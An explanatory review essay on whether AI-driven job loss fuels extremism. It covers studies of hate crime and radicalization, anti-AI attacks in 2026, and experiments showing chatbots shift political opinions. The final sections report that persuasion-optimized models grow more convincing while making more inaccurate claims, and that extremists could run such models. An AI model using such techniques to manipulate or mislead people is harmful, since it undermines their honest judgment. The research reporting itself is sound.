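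If that threshold applies elsewhere, AI would have to cause far more unemployment than it has so far to produce even nonviolent right-wing crime. Payroll records show a drop in hiring, but it has left few young American graduates out of work.

*A Statistical Analysis of Crime against Foreigners in Unified Germany* (Krueger and Pischke, 1997) used newspaper reports to count attacks on foreigners by county in the early 1990s. Violence was more common in the former East Germany and increased with distance from the old border. After accounting for whether a county was in the east, the study found that unemployment and wages had little relationship with the violence.

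The two studies differ on why eastern Germany had more violence than the west. The east also had more unemployment, so any comparison across the whole country will find that the two are correlated. Falk and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that unemployment explained most of the difference in violence. Krueger and Pischke's results suggest that the cause was something else about the east, such as its political history or weaker policing after reunification.

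More recent evidence favors Krueger and Pischke. In *Refugees welcome?*, Entorf and Lange (2023) studied the arrival of more than a million refugees in Germany in 2014 and 2015. The government assigned refugees to districts by quota, so neither could choose the other, and researchers can compare how similar arrivals affected different places. Attacks on refugees and their accommodation rose from almost none in 2011 to 925 in 2015.

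Where the attacks happened depended on more than the size of the inflow. The arrival of refugees led to more hate crime in districts that had few foreign-born residents, had seen attacks on foreigners in the early 1990s, or had strongly supported the Nazi party before 1933. These patterns held in both east and west. Local economic conditions mattered little once Entorf and Lange accounted for the difference between east and west.

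They also used police records, which addresses the objection that the newspapers used in the 1997 study may have ignored attacks in places where hostility to foreigners is most common. The police data contained 50% more incidents than a comparable newspaper-based set. If missing newspaper reports had hidden an effect of unemployment in the 1990s, it should have appeared in the police data, but it didn't.

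The German results are compatible if unemployment mostly affects minor offenses. Newspapers report arson and assault more readily than a swastika on a wall, so Krueger and Pischke's newspaper data probably covered mainly violent crimes, for which Falk and his co-authors also found only a weak relationship with unemployment. Entorf and Lange's data included lesser offenses, but only those at refugee accommodation.

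### People who commit extremist crimes

To find out whether the people who committed the crimes had lost their jobs, researchers have to study the offenders rather than places. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Michael Wolfowicz and three colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies from democratic countries and examined 101 factors. It treated attitudes (justifying violence), intentions (being willing to use it) and behavior (having taken part in it) as separate outcomes. This is close to McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between radical opinion and radical action.

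The table shows their average correlations for the factors most relevant to displacement. An asterisk means the margin of error includes zero, and a dash means they had no pooled figure.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being unemployed | .05 | .06* | .19 |
| Having recently lost a job | – | – | .37 |
| Feeling personally deprived | .11 | .14* | – |
| Feeling that one's group is deprived | .16 | .36 | – |
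| Strong identification with one's group | .07 | .25 | – |
| Peers who break the law or hold radical views | .17 | – | .30 |
| Criminal record | .29 | – | .35 |
| Earlier time in prison | – | – | .63 |

Unemployed people are barely more likely than others to justify violence. By the review's estimate, the correlation between unemployment and justifying violence is about .05 higher in samples with ten percentage points more men, although this comes from only nine samples. Willingness to use violence is much more closely related to feeling that one's group is deprived than to feeling personally deprived, which fits Runciman's distinction between the two.

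More surprisingly, the last column shows that unemployment has a larger correlation with violence than with approval of it, and that recent job loss has one of the largest correlations in the table. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that losing a job does little to people's opinions but makes those who are already extreme more likely to act.

Terrorists are so rare that a survey of the public would find none, so a study might compare 500 known terrorists with 500 ordinary people, which greatly raises the correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of attackers and 10% of everyone else are unemployed. The correlation between unemployment and attacking is about .35 in a sample that is half attackers, but about .003 in a population where one person in 100,000 is an attacker. The underlying risk is the same in both cases, with about 4 in 100,000 unemployed people attacking,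 compared with about 0.7 in 100,000 others. The behavior column is not directly comparable with the attitudes column because the attitudes column comes mostly from ordinary surveys.

The job-loss figure also rests on only two samples, and the seven behind the unemployment figure gave conflicting results. Studies in Britain and the Netherlands found more unemployment among violent extremists than in the general population. A study of Islamist terrorists in the United States found no significant difference, and a study of Palestinian terrorists found that 90% had full-time jobs, compared with 60% of the Palestinian population. The average correlation was significantly larger in European samples than in others.

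Finally, the life that leads to violence can also cause unemployment. The largest correlation in the table is with past imprisonment, and former prisoners have trouble finding work. A man who spends his days with a violent group may quit his job or lose it. Wolfowicz and colleagues conclude that the factors that predict ordinary crime, such as criminal history and a taste for risk, predict extremist violence better than social background does. They warn against inferring from their correlations what would happen if someone's circumstances changed.

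### American extremists with and without violence

Two studies of American offenders examine the step from extremism to violence. Both use a University of Maryland database of U.S. extremists, compiled from news reports, court records and other public sources. Gary LaFree and colleagues, in *Correlates of Violent Political Extremism in the United States* (2018), compared violent and nonviolent extremists in a sample of about 1,470 people, nine in ten of them men. The violent extremists were less likely to have had stable work and more likely to have radical friends, a criminal record or a history of mental illness.

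Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2017) used the same database to test significance quest theory. They found that economic losses, social losses such as rejection, and having radicalized people in one's social network each predicted violence separately.

Everyone in these studies was already an extremist who had come to public attention, so the results can't show whether losing work makes people extremists. The results do fit an older idea from criminology, that a steady job restrains people because it gives them something to lose. If that idea is right, a layoff might raise the risk of violence most among the few laid-off workers who already belong to an extremist scene, because a nonviolent member who loses his job has fewer reasons to stay nonviolent.

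The two studies share most of their cases, so they are not independent evidence. Both also rely on news reports and court records. Journalists investigate killers' lives more thoroughly than those of people convicted of vandalism, so they are more likely to discover that a killer had been fired.

### Educated terrorists

The best-known argument against an economic explanation comes from the economist Alan Krueger and the Middle East historian Jitka Malečková in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003). They compared 129 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah who had died in its military actions with Lebanese people of similar ages. The fighters were slightly less likely to have come from poor families (28%, compared with 33%) and more likely to have had at least secondary schooling (47%, compared with 38%). In Palestinian opinion polls, support for attacks on Israelis did not fall with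 education, and unemployed people were no more likely than others to support them.

This is good evidence against the idea that poverty or ignorance produces terrorists. It is weaker evidence against relative deprivation, because educated people often expect more. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), found far more graduates, and especially engineers, among Islamist militants from Muslim countries than in the population. They attribute this partly to economic crises that left graduates without the careers their degrees had promised. The exception was Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good job prospects and were not more common among militants.

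Among studies of past offenders, Gambetta and Hertog's comes closest to the case of young people whom AI keeps out of office jobs. But they also think that a preference for order and clear answers drew engineers to Islamism, and they found few engineers in left-wing groups. The graduates in their study lived under governments that repressed peaceful opposition, and established Islamist movements were recruiting on their campuses. Most American or European graduates with the same disappointment can vote, protest or organize without much risk.

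### Why unemployment seldom leads to violence

Even if unemployment raises the risk, it would change the number of attacks less than one might expect. In the invented example above, unemployed people are six times as likely as others to attack. Suppose that this is entirely because they are unemployed, and that unemployment then doubles from 10% to 20%. The number of attackers would rise by only a third, from three to four in a city of 300,000, because six in ten of the original attackers were not unemployed. That change would be hard to distinguish from chance in a study of a few hundred places, so the weak results for violent crime do not prove that unemployment has no effect. The few attacks on AI targets in 2026 are just as hard to interpret.

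Resignation also reduces the number of people who act. An attack takes planning, money and some belief that it will achieve something. Marienthal's unemployed withdrew from politics and from their library, and the routine workers Kurer studied were more likely to abstain from voting once they had lost their jobs. The review's pooled figures for violence, .37 for recent job loss and .19 for unemployment, also fit the suggestion that a recent layoff matters more than long unemployment, though they come from different studies.

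Violent groups may turn away people who want to join. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argued in *The Quality of Terror* (2005) that more people volunteer when the economy is bad, and the group picks the most capable. The members researchers can study will then be better educated than average, even if hardship drove many of them, and many of the rejected applicants, to volunteer. This would explain why Krueger and Malečková found educated militants, and it would mean the economy can still matter.

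In *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (2012), Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor studied Palestinian suicide attackers between 2000 and 2006. Where unemployment was high, the attackers were better educated, older and more experienced, and they attacked more important targets. Unemployment can therefore make attacks more harmful without making them more frequent, which a count of attacks would miss. Screening of recruits matters much less for people who attack alone, since no group has to accept them.

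Recruits also need to meet someone who can bring them in, and people who lose their jobs tend to meet fewer people. Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), collected data on choirs, bowling clubs, animal breeders' associations and other clubs in 229 German towns between the world wars. In towns where the number of clubs per resident was one standard deviation higher, people joined the Nazi party at least 15% faster. Party membership in turn predicted how well the party did in elections. In states with more stable governments, the number of clubs made no difference.

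This contradicts a common picture of the extremist recruit as an isolated man. Party members could recruit people they already sang or bowled with, who had reason to trust them. Joining the Nazi party was legal for most of those years and was not itself violence, but the results on American offenders and the pooled correlation for peers also point to personal ties. In Marienthal, by contrast, the unemployed dropped out of their clubs. If recruitment runs through clubs and friends, unemployment gives people a grievance but also removes some of the acquaintances who might have recruited them.

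Isolated people may now find radical contacts online. Wolfowicz and colleagues found a correlation of .31 between violence and online contact with extremists, about the same as for radical peers, but the estimate comes from only two samples. People who are already radicalized also look for others like themselves, so online contact may follow radicalization as often as it causes it.

### When an armed group pays

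Melissa Dell, Benjamin Feigenberg and Kensuke Teshima, in *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (2019), found that losing manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition increased cocaine trafficking and violence in Mexico. The effect was larger where international drug cartels already operated, and where the job losses fell mainly on less-skilled men.

Their explanation follows the economist Gary Becker, who argued that people choose crime partly by comparing what it pays with what legal work pays. When a plant closes, legal wages fall or disappear, so more people will work for a cartel, and for less pay. Trafficking through the area becomes more profitable, and rival cartels fight to control it. This explanation does not depend on anyone feeling humiliated, unsure of who they are or resentful of another group.

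Dell and her co-authors found that displacement can lead to large-scale violence, but their result doesn't transfer easily to extremism. A cartel offers a replacement for the wage, a laid-off worker's most direct loss. Most extremist groups in rich countries have no wages to offer, and many ask members for money. Economic motives are more plausible for recruits to armed groups that do pay, as Islamic State did when it controlled territory in Iraq and Syria.

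## Whom displaced people blame, from immigrants to AI companies

People can join a cartel for the wage without blaming anyone, but explanations based on status or resentment require an enemy, because people can't join a fight over a lost job without deciding who took it. *Why I Took the Blackpill* (Golbeck, Chen and Leitch, 2026) examines posts in which incels ("involuntary celibates", an online community built around hostility to women) described how they came to their beliefs. In these accounts, the men looked for someone to blame after a period of isolation and psychological trouble, and before they adopted the ideology. By the time they wrote, they held beliefs that supplied a culprit, so they may have made the order of events neater than it was. Their early troubles also concerned looks and loneliness more than work.

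A laid-off clerk can blame immigrants, foreign factories, her employer, the government, the machine or the company that sells it. Whom she blames changes which group attracts her at the fourth link of the chain.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

The political scientist Nicole Wu argued in "Misattributed Blame?" that Americans tend to blame foreigners for harm caused by automation. In a nationally representative survey from the 2016 election, she found that workers in occupations that were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration, even after she controlled for the usual explanations. But an assembler whose job a robot could do often faces import competition too, so some of the opposition to trade may be an accurate response to that threat rather than misplaced blame.

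Diana Mutz wrote in 2021 that most economists attribute the loss of American factory jobs mainly to automation, while the public mostly blames trade. The public overstates the role of trade, but trade did contribute. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese competition reduced US employment by 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011.

Immigrants are a clearer case, because they don't install the robots. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz published 12 studies in 2020 with 31,581 participants. Seven used existing American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, in which people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. Two others, one of them an experiment, linked the same worry to support for restrictive immigration policies. People who worried about automation saw immigrants as a threat to jobs and resources and to their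 culture and values. In a final experiment about layoffs, automation led participants to discriminate more against immigrants.

Some people worry about everything, which could explain the survey results even if no one shifted blame. The experiments are better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to think about automation. But they measure only a first reaction, and wanting less immigration is a lawful opinion, far from joining a group that attacks immigrants.

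People may also choose a remedy that doesn't fit the cause. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik had Americans read about layoffs with different causes and choose between no government action, payments to the workers and limits on imports. Support for import limits rose most when the company had moved production abroad, especially to a poorer country, but it also rose when the cause was new technology. Bad management was the only cause that did not raise support for import limits, and the only one that raised support for payments. In the experiment on offshoring, automation and bankruptcy discussed earlier, only offshoring increased the demand for authoritarian leaders. Together, the experiments suggest that automation makes people want protection from imports but angers them less than a foreign competitor does.

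One reason may be that losing a job to a machine is less humiliating. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found in 2019 that people would rather see a colleague replaced by another person than by a robot, but would rather lose their own job to a robot. Workers are more likely to compare themselves with a human replacement, so in the terms of significance quest theory, those replaced by a robot lose their income but keep more of their sense of worth.

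Factory workers blamed trade for some of the job losses that robots caused. Graduates may now be making the opposite mistake, blaming AI for some of the harm that interest rates and remote work did to their job prospects. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, reports a Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, while the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%. Gallup attributed the anger to fears that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs. Employers encourage this belief when they cite AI as the reason for layoffs, whether or not that is true.

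Politicians could still redirect the anger. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that found North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divisions, which politicians could exploit. Losing similar jobs might then turn one voter against technology companies and another against immigrants, much as Chinese competition moved some American counties left and others right.

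### When nobody seems to have made the decision

Even someone who correctly blames AI has to decide which person or organization to be angry with. In April 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, proposed a theory of how people decide this. The Soufan Center, a nonprofit that researches security threats, summarizes the theory's central idea in its briefing *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). This idea, the accountability gap, is that AI systems spread a harmful decision across so many people and organizations that nobody can identify who made it.

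An insurer might buy software that an outside company built on another company's AI model. If a manager uses the software's forecasts to set next year's staffing and a claims clerk loses her job, it is hard to say who is responsible, because the engineers have never heard of her and the manager followed a forecast. Veilleux-Lepage sees the same pattern when software refuses somebody's benefits or when a soldier has seconds to approve a target that an AI system selected.

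He draws on research suggesting that discontented people seldom turn violent unless they can name someone responsible. He argues that when the real decision-makers are out of sight, some people will turn on the visible faces of AI, such as chief executives, researchers, the councilman who voted for a data center, or the data center itself. He also expects attackers to choose easier targets as prominent ones hire guards.

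Veilleux-Lepage sorts grievances about AI into three domains:

- **Economic order:** lost jobs, the concentration of wealth in a few companies, and the costs that data centers impose on the places around them.
- **State and institutional power:** governments that fail to regulate AI or that use it for surveillance and war, and the fear that AI could destroy humanity.
- **Social and personal fabric:** isolation, the loss of an occupational or cultural identity, and direct injury, such as a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

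Job loss is therefore only part of one domain. Its effects can spread to the others when a dismissed worker concludes that the state has abandoned her, or feels that being replaced by a machine shows her skills were never worth much. Veilleux-Lepage cites Gidron and Hall's work on status for the second of these reactions. He adds that companies adopt AI faster than courts, regulators and retraining programs can respond, so people with a real complaint find no lawful way to pursue it.

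Much of the scheme extends the work of Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a history of anti-technology extremism. Anti-technology extremists justify or use violence to stop technological development. Lubrano identifies three recurring concerns. The Soufan Center (2025) describes the first two as material security, which includes jobs, and ontological security, meaning people's sense of who they are and what control they have. The third is the fear that technology threatens humanity or nature. He finds these concerns among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who agree on little else. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* also warns against treating anti-technology extremism as one ideology. Veilleux-Lepage thinks anger about AI will spread well beyond these circles, often to people who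 belong to no movement, and he adds the accountability gap to explain whom they will attack.

He acknowledges that his argument is a theory based on historical parallels and a few early cases, and that he has not tested it on representative data. He also addresses the objection that hundreds of millions of people have some grievance about AI but only a few have allegedly attacked anyone. He answers that grievances are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence, and that other processes, such as those McCauley and Moskalenko describe, determine which few people act.

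That answer defends the theory but makes it harder to test. The three domains cover unemployment, electricity bills, war, loneliness and human extinction, so almost anybody who attacked an AI company would have a grievance in one of them. To refute the claim that such a grievance is necessary, a critic would have to find an attacker who had no grievance against AI. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which grievance leads to violence most often, or whether attacks increase where responsibility is hardest to trace.

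The gap may also be narrower for layoffs than Veilleux-Lepage suggests. A dismissed clerk knows which company dismissed her, and the company may have publicly blamed AI. She can also name the head of OpenAI, whereas few furniture workers could have named a Chinese exporter. The theory is a much better fit for a graduate who can't find a job, since she has no employer to blame and can't tell whether AI played any part. But people who can't identify a culprit may give up, and the theory doesn't explain when they would do that rather than blame a substitute.

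### Machine breakers who knew whom to blame

The Luddites fit the claim that displacement leads to violence better than anyone who has attacked an AI target. They were English textile workers who began smashing machinery in 1811 and destroyed nearly a thousand knitting frames in the first three months. The frames were an old invention, and the Nottinghamshire knitters objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods, hired untrained workers and cut the rate for each piece. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the accepted rate. Most of the violence was against property, but in 1812 Luddites in Yorkshire shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. Unions were illegal at the time, and Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime.

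Economists have better measurements for the Swing riots of 1830, when farm laborers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks and broke the threshing machines that had replaced their winter work. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used old newspaper advertisements for farm sales and equipment to identify which parishes had the machines, and found that those parishes were more likely to have riots. Because these parishes might have differed in other ways, they also used the share of heavy soil as an instrument. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop the machines threshed best, and soil type was set long before the machines were invented. This method also linked the machines to more rioting. There was less rioting where laborers could find other work, and more where landowners had already impoverished them by enclosing common land.

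This is strong evidence that losing work to a machine can lead people to break the law together, but weaker evidence about extremism. The rioters mostly wanted higher wages and the machines gone, and they are not known to have killed anybody, though the authorities hanged 19 of them and transported about 500 to Australia. Unlike a young graduate who can't get an office job today, they lost their work at the same time as their neighbors, to a machine in a nearby barn whose owner they knew, and most of them could not vote.

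### The attacks of 2026

On April 10, 2026, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. According to the federal complaint, he had written a document about a plan to kill Altman and about humanity's "impending extinction" through AI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The document also appeared to list the heads of other AI companies.

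None of these allegations involve a lost job. His lawyer says he was working at a pizzeria and attending community college, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. He may have feared for his future career, but he wrote about his fear for humanity. The case also doesn't fit the accountability gap well, since he seems to have had no difficulty deciding who was responsible.

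Before the attack he had joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and he posted regularly on its chat server. The group has since distanced itself from the attack. If the allegations are true, belonging to a lawful movement that shared his fears did not keep him from carrying it out. McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between holding an opinion and acting on it applies here, because many other members hold the same opinion and none of them is accused of acting on it this way.

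He has pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, as Newsday reported in May, and he also faces federal charges. At a hearing on July 8, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His lawyer told the court that he had been in acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. If the defense is right, illness may explain why he acted better than his beliefs about AI do, though those beliefs may better explain his choice of target.

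In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, puts part of the responsibility on the AI industry. She notes that Altman, Elon Musk and others have themselves warned of catastrophe, and that the suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. She argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and accept more extreme measures. Yet such warnings have reached an enormous audience, and some of the people issuing them are sincere. The case of one alleged attacker can't show how much the warnings add to the risk.

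Abrams also cites the Zizians, a small group whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The group has been linked to six deaths. The victims included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent but nobody who worked for an AI company, so counting these deaths as attacks on AI would be misleading.

In the other widely cited case, four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently backed a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". His young son was at home, and neither of them was hurt. Gibson continued to support the project. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) called it the first time that local opposition to data centers had turned violent. In April, police had not identified a suspect, according to CBS News.

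Nobody knows whether the unidentified gunman had lost a job. Abrams (2026) points out in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that the note is the only immediate evidence of a motive. It concerns a building that residents opposed because of its effects on their neighborhood and the environment. The Soufan Center cites local officials as an example of targets that become more attractive as technology executives improve their security. Gibson's case came before the attack on Altman, so it can't be a reaction to the security measures that followed. A simpler explanation is that Gibson's vote was local news and he lived nearby.

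A few other incidents are even harder to interpret. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack them. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near Altman's property. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge, and Nolan reported that it was unclear whether the shot was related to Altman.

The incident closest to an economic grievance was an April 2026 fire that did not involve AI. It destroyed a huge warehouse in Ontario, California, and caused about $500 million in damage. Federal prosecutors accuse a worker there of starting it and say he complained about his pay while filming himself. Veilleux-Lepage treats the case as a model of what a displaced worker might one day do, although the accused man had a job.

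### Whether radicalization against AI is growing

Two violent incidents in one week led several researchers to expect more. The Program on Extremism's *Understanding Anti-Technology Extremism* reports that a panel including Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage described a threat that was starting to become real in the United States. Available measurements show opposition to AI growing quickly but give little sign that it is becoming more extreme.

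The most detailed data come from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), for which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from ChatGPT's release to June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four support it, two host arguments between the sides, and four discuss AI in general. The researchers used an AI model, which they checked against human judgments, to label each usable post as toxic or not. A toxic post is one rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.

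In the 21 communities that exist to fight over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general communities. Usable posts there rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. The toxic share rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and has since stayed between about 27% and 35% each month. Major events, such as the controversy over AI imitations of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli in March 2025, brought many more posts without making them noticeably more toxic.

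Communities that defend AI were at least as toxic as those that oppose it (35.6% and 29.1%, a difference that could be due to chance). In the anti-AI communities, the most common targets of abuse were members of the public who use or support AI, not companies. They were attacked in 46.5% of toxic posts. This gives some support to the idea that people shift blame to whoever is visible, although quarrels between the two sides would produce the same result.

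Zhang and colleagues also identified 3,312 posts about actions against AI. Almost all the actions were nonviolent, such as altering images so that AI models learn the wrong thing from them, blocking programs that collect training data, and organizing boycotts. Within the same community, people who posted about such actions were less likely than others to post toxic content, another sign that angry posts don't reliably predict who will act.

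A stable rate is only partly reassuring. Toxic posts in the 21 communities still rose from roughly 30 a month to more than 1,200, and if a tiny fraction of hostile people become violent, more hostile people means more attacks. Zhang and colleagues also excluded posts that users or moderators had deleted, which probably included the worst threats. Above all, rudeness is not the same as radicalization, and the posts don't show whether their writers had lost work.

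The Soufan Center, which looks specifically for threats, reaches a similar conclusion. In May 2026 it said the number of violent comments about AI and data centers was small but growing. Its *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), published in July, found that explicit, credible threats were still a fraction of the content opposing data centers. Most complaints concerned electricity, water and local economic effects, and worries about automation were often part of a broader anger at corporations.

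Support for political violence in general had not risen much before the attacks. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) describes a survey of more than 8,000 adults in which support for political violence and willingness to take part in it were largely stable from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the share who thought it justified in at least some circumstances rose slightly. The survey included no questions about AI.

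American security agencies have nevertheless begun to treat anti-technology extremism as a category of threat. IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* quotes WIRED, which obtained more than 1,000 pages of reports on "anti-technology extremists" from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centers. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026), an opinion piece in a socialist magazine, calls this a way to silence critics of AI and free technology companies from democratic control. Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) takes anti-technology violence seriously but also warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security problem.

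Veilleux-Lepage thinks that labeling lawful protesters extremists would increase the violence, because they would have less reason to stay within the law. His main evidence is a comparison of movements against nuclear power. Governments that negotiated early avoided the worst escalation, while in France, where police killed one protester and injured more than 100 others at a reactor site in 1977, parts of the movement turned to sabotage. But governments may have used more force where protesters were already more militant. The more direct objection to a broad category of extremism is practical, since hundreds of local groups oppose data centers and almost none of their members will ever hurt anyone. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* suggests that analysts look for a specific target, scouting, the ability to carry out an attack and steps toward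 doing so, none of which depends on a person's opinion of AI.

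## How far AI can move people's beliefs

Whom displaced workers blame depends partly on what they read and whom they talk to. The second half of the claim about AI and radicalization is that generative AI gives extreme ideas more influence as people decide whom to blame. Researchers can't ethically test this by trying to turn volunteers into extremists, so they have measured how far AI can change opinions on ordinary political issues and belief in conspiracy theories.

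Early work dealt with written propaganda. In 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues published an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans. Some read an article from a real foreign propaganda campaign, some read a version by GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, and some read neither. About 47% of those who read the original agreed with its main claim, as did about 44% of those who read the AI version and about 24% of those who read neither. The AI version was cheaper to produce but no more convincing than the original.

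### What one conversation can do

Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side of a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, they moved 9.4 points more toward the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people only read a 200-word message it wrote.

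A month after talking with GPT-4o, people had kept between 36% and 42% of the change in their beliefs, so an average shift of 9.4 points would shrink to three or four.

Opinions about famous politicians are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot had moved almost four points toward her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump one had moved more than two points toward him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, reaching about ten points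 in Canada. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was not huge but well above what campaign advertisements usually achieve.

AI is often at least as persuasive as people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Without information about its opponent, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human. When it had details such as the opponent's age, gender, education and politics, it was more persuasive in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. On topics where people held strong opinions, this advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers measured opinions only right after the debate, so the effect may not have lasted.

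*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extends the comparison to elite debaters, including four world champions, and reports that AI was more persuasive. But the participants were typing to strangers, and a model's speed at producing arguments is a large advantage in that setting. Recruiters for extremist movements have often been friends or fellow club members, as in the German towns where the Nazi party grew fastest. No experiment has compared a chatbot with a long-time friend.

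### Facts, training and personal data

A model's persuasiveness depends heavily on how many factual claims it makes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions based on different theories of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Some of the more psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

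Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, a chatbot that makes 25 claims instead of 5 would be six points more persuasive, although part of the association may come from other features that good arguments share. When Lin and colleagues told a model to use no factual claims, it became much less persuasive, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a *Science* commentary on both studies.

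Training for persuasion also makes chatbots more persuasive, especially weaker models. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Among the openly available models they tested, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points. For a small model that could run on a laptop, the shift rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Building models with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points.

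This result may matter more to extremist groups than the performance of the best commercial models, because a group that runs its own model doesn't have to get around a company's safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such methods could help people promote radical political or religious ideologies. An extremist group would still have to get people to talk to its chatbot.

Personalization, or tailoring arguments to the individual, has added little persuasive effect in the large experiments, although writers on AI persuasion have often worried about it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models participants' initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and in some versions also nine demographic and political details. Personalization added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues,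 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues.

Some smaller studies had suggested that personalization makes AI more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 with personal data did significantly better than GPT-4 without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fixed a calculation error in *Author Correction*, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The estimated advantage was still large, so the experiment may have had too few participants to settle the matter. Sandra Matz and colleagues found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that people rated messages as more persuasive when these matched their personality or politics. But Hui Bai and colleagues note in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*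 that people can admire a message without changing their minds.

Personal data may add so little because someone who types an objection in a conversation gets an answer to it, whatever the model knows about her age or education. If people are persuaded mostly by new facts, many of the same facts will also persuade different people. Better models or richer data could still make personal data more useful. Hackenburg and Margetts had found no gain from tailoring messages to demographic traits, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they suggested that this result might be a lower bound.

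### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of what the models told people was accurate, but the most persuasive setups did worse. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check more than 466,000 claims, after testing it against professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the setups designed for maximum persuasion, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, almost twice the average.

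False claims did not seem to make these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of good ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

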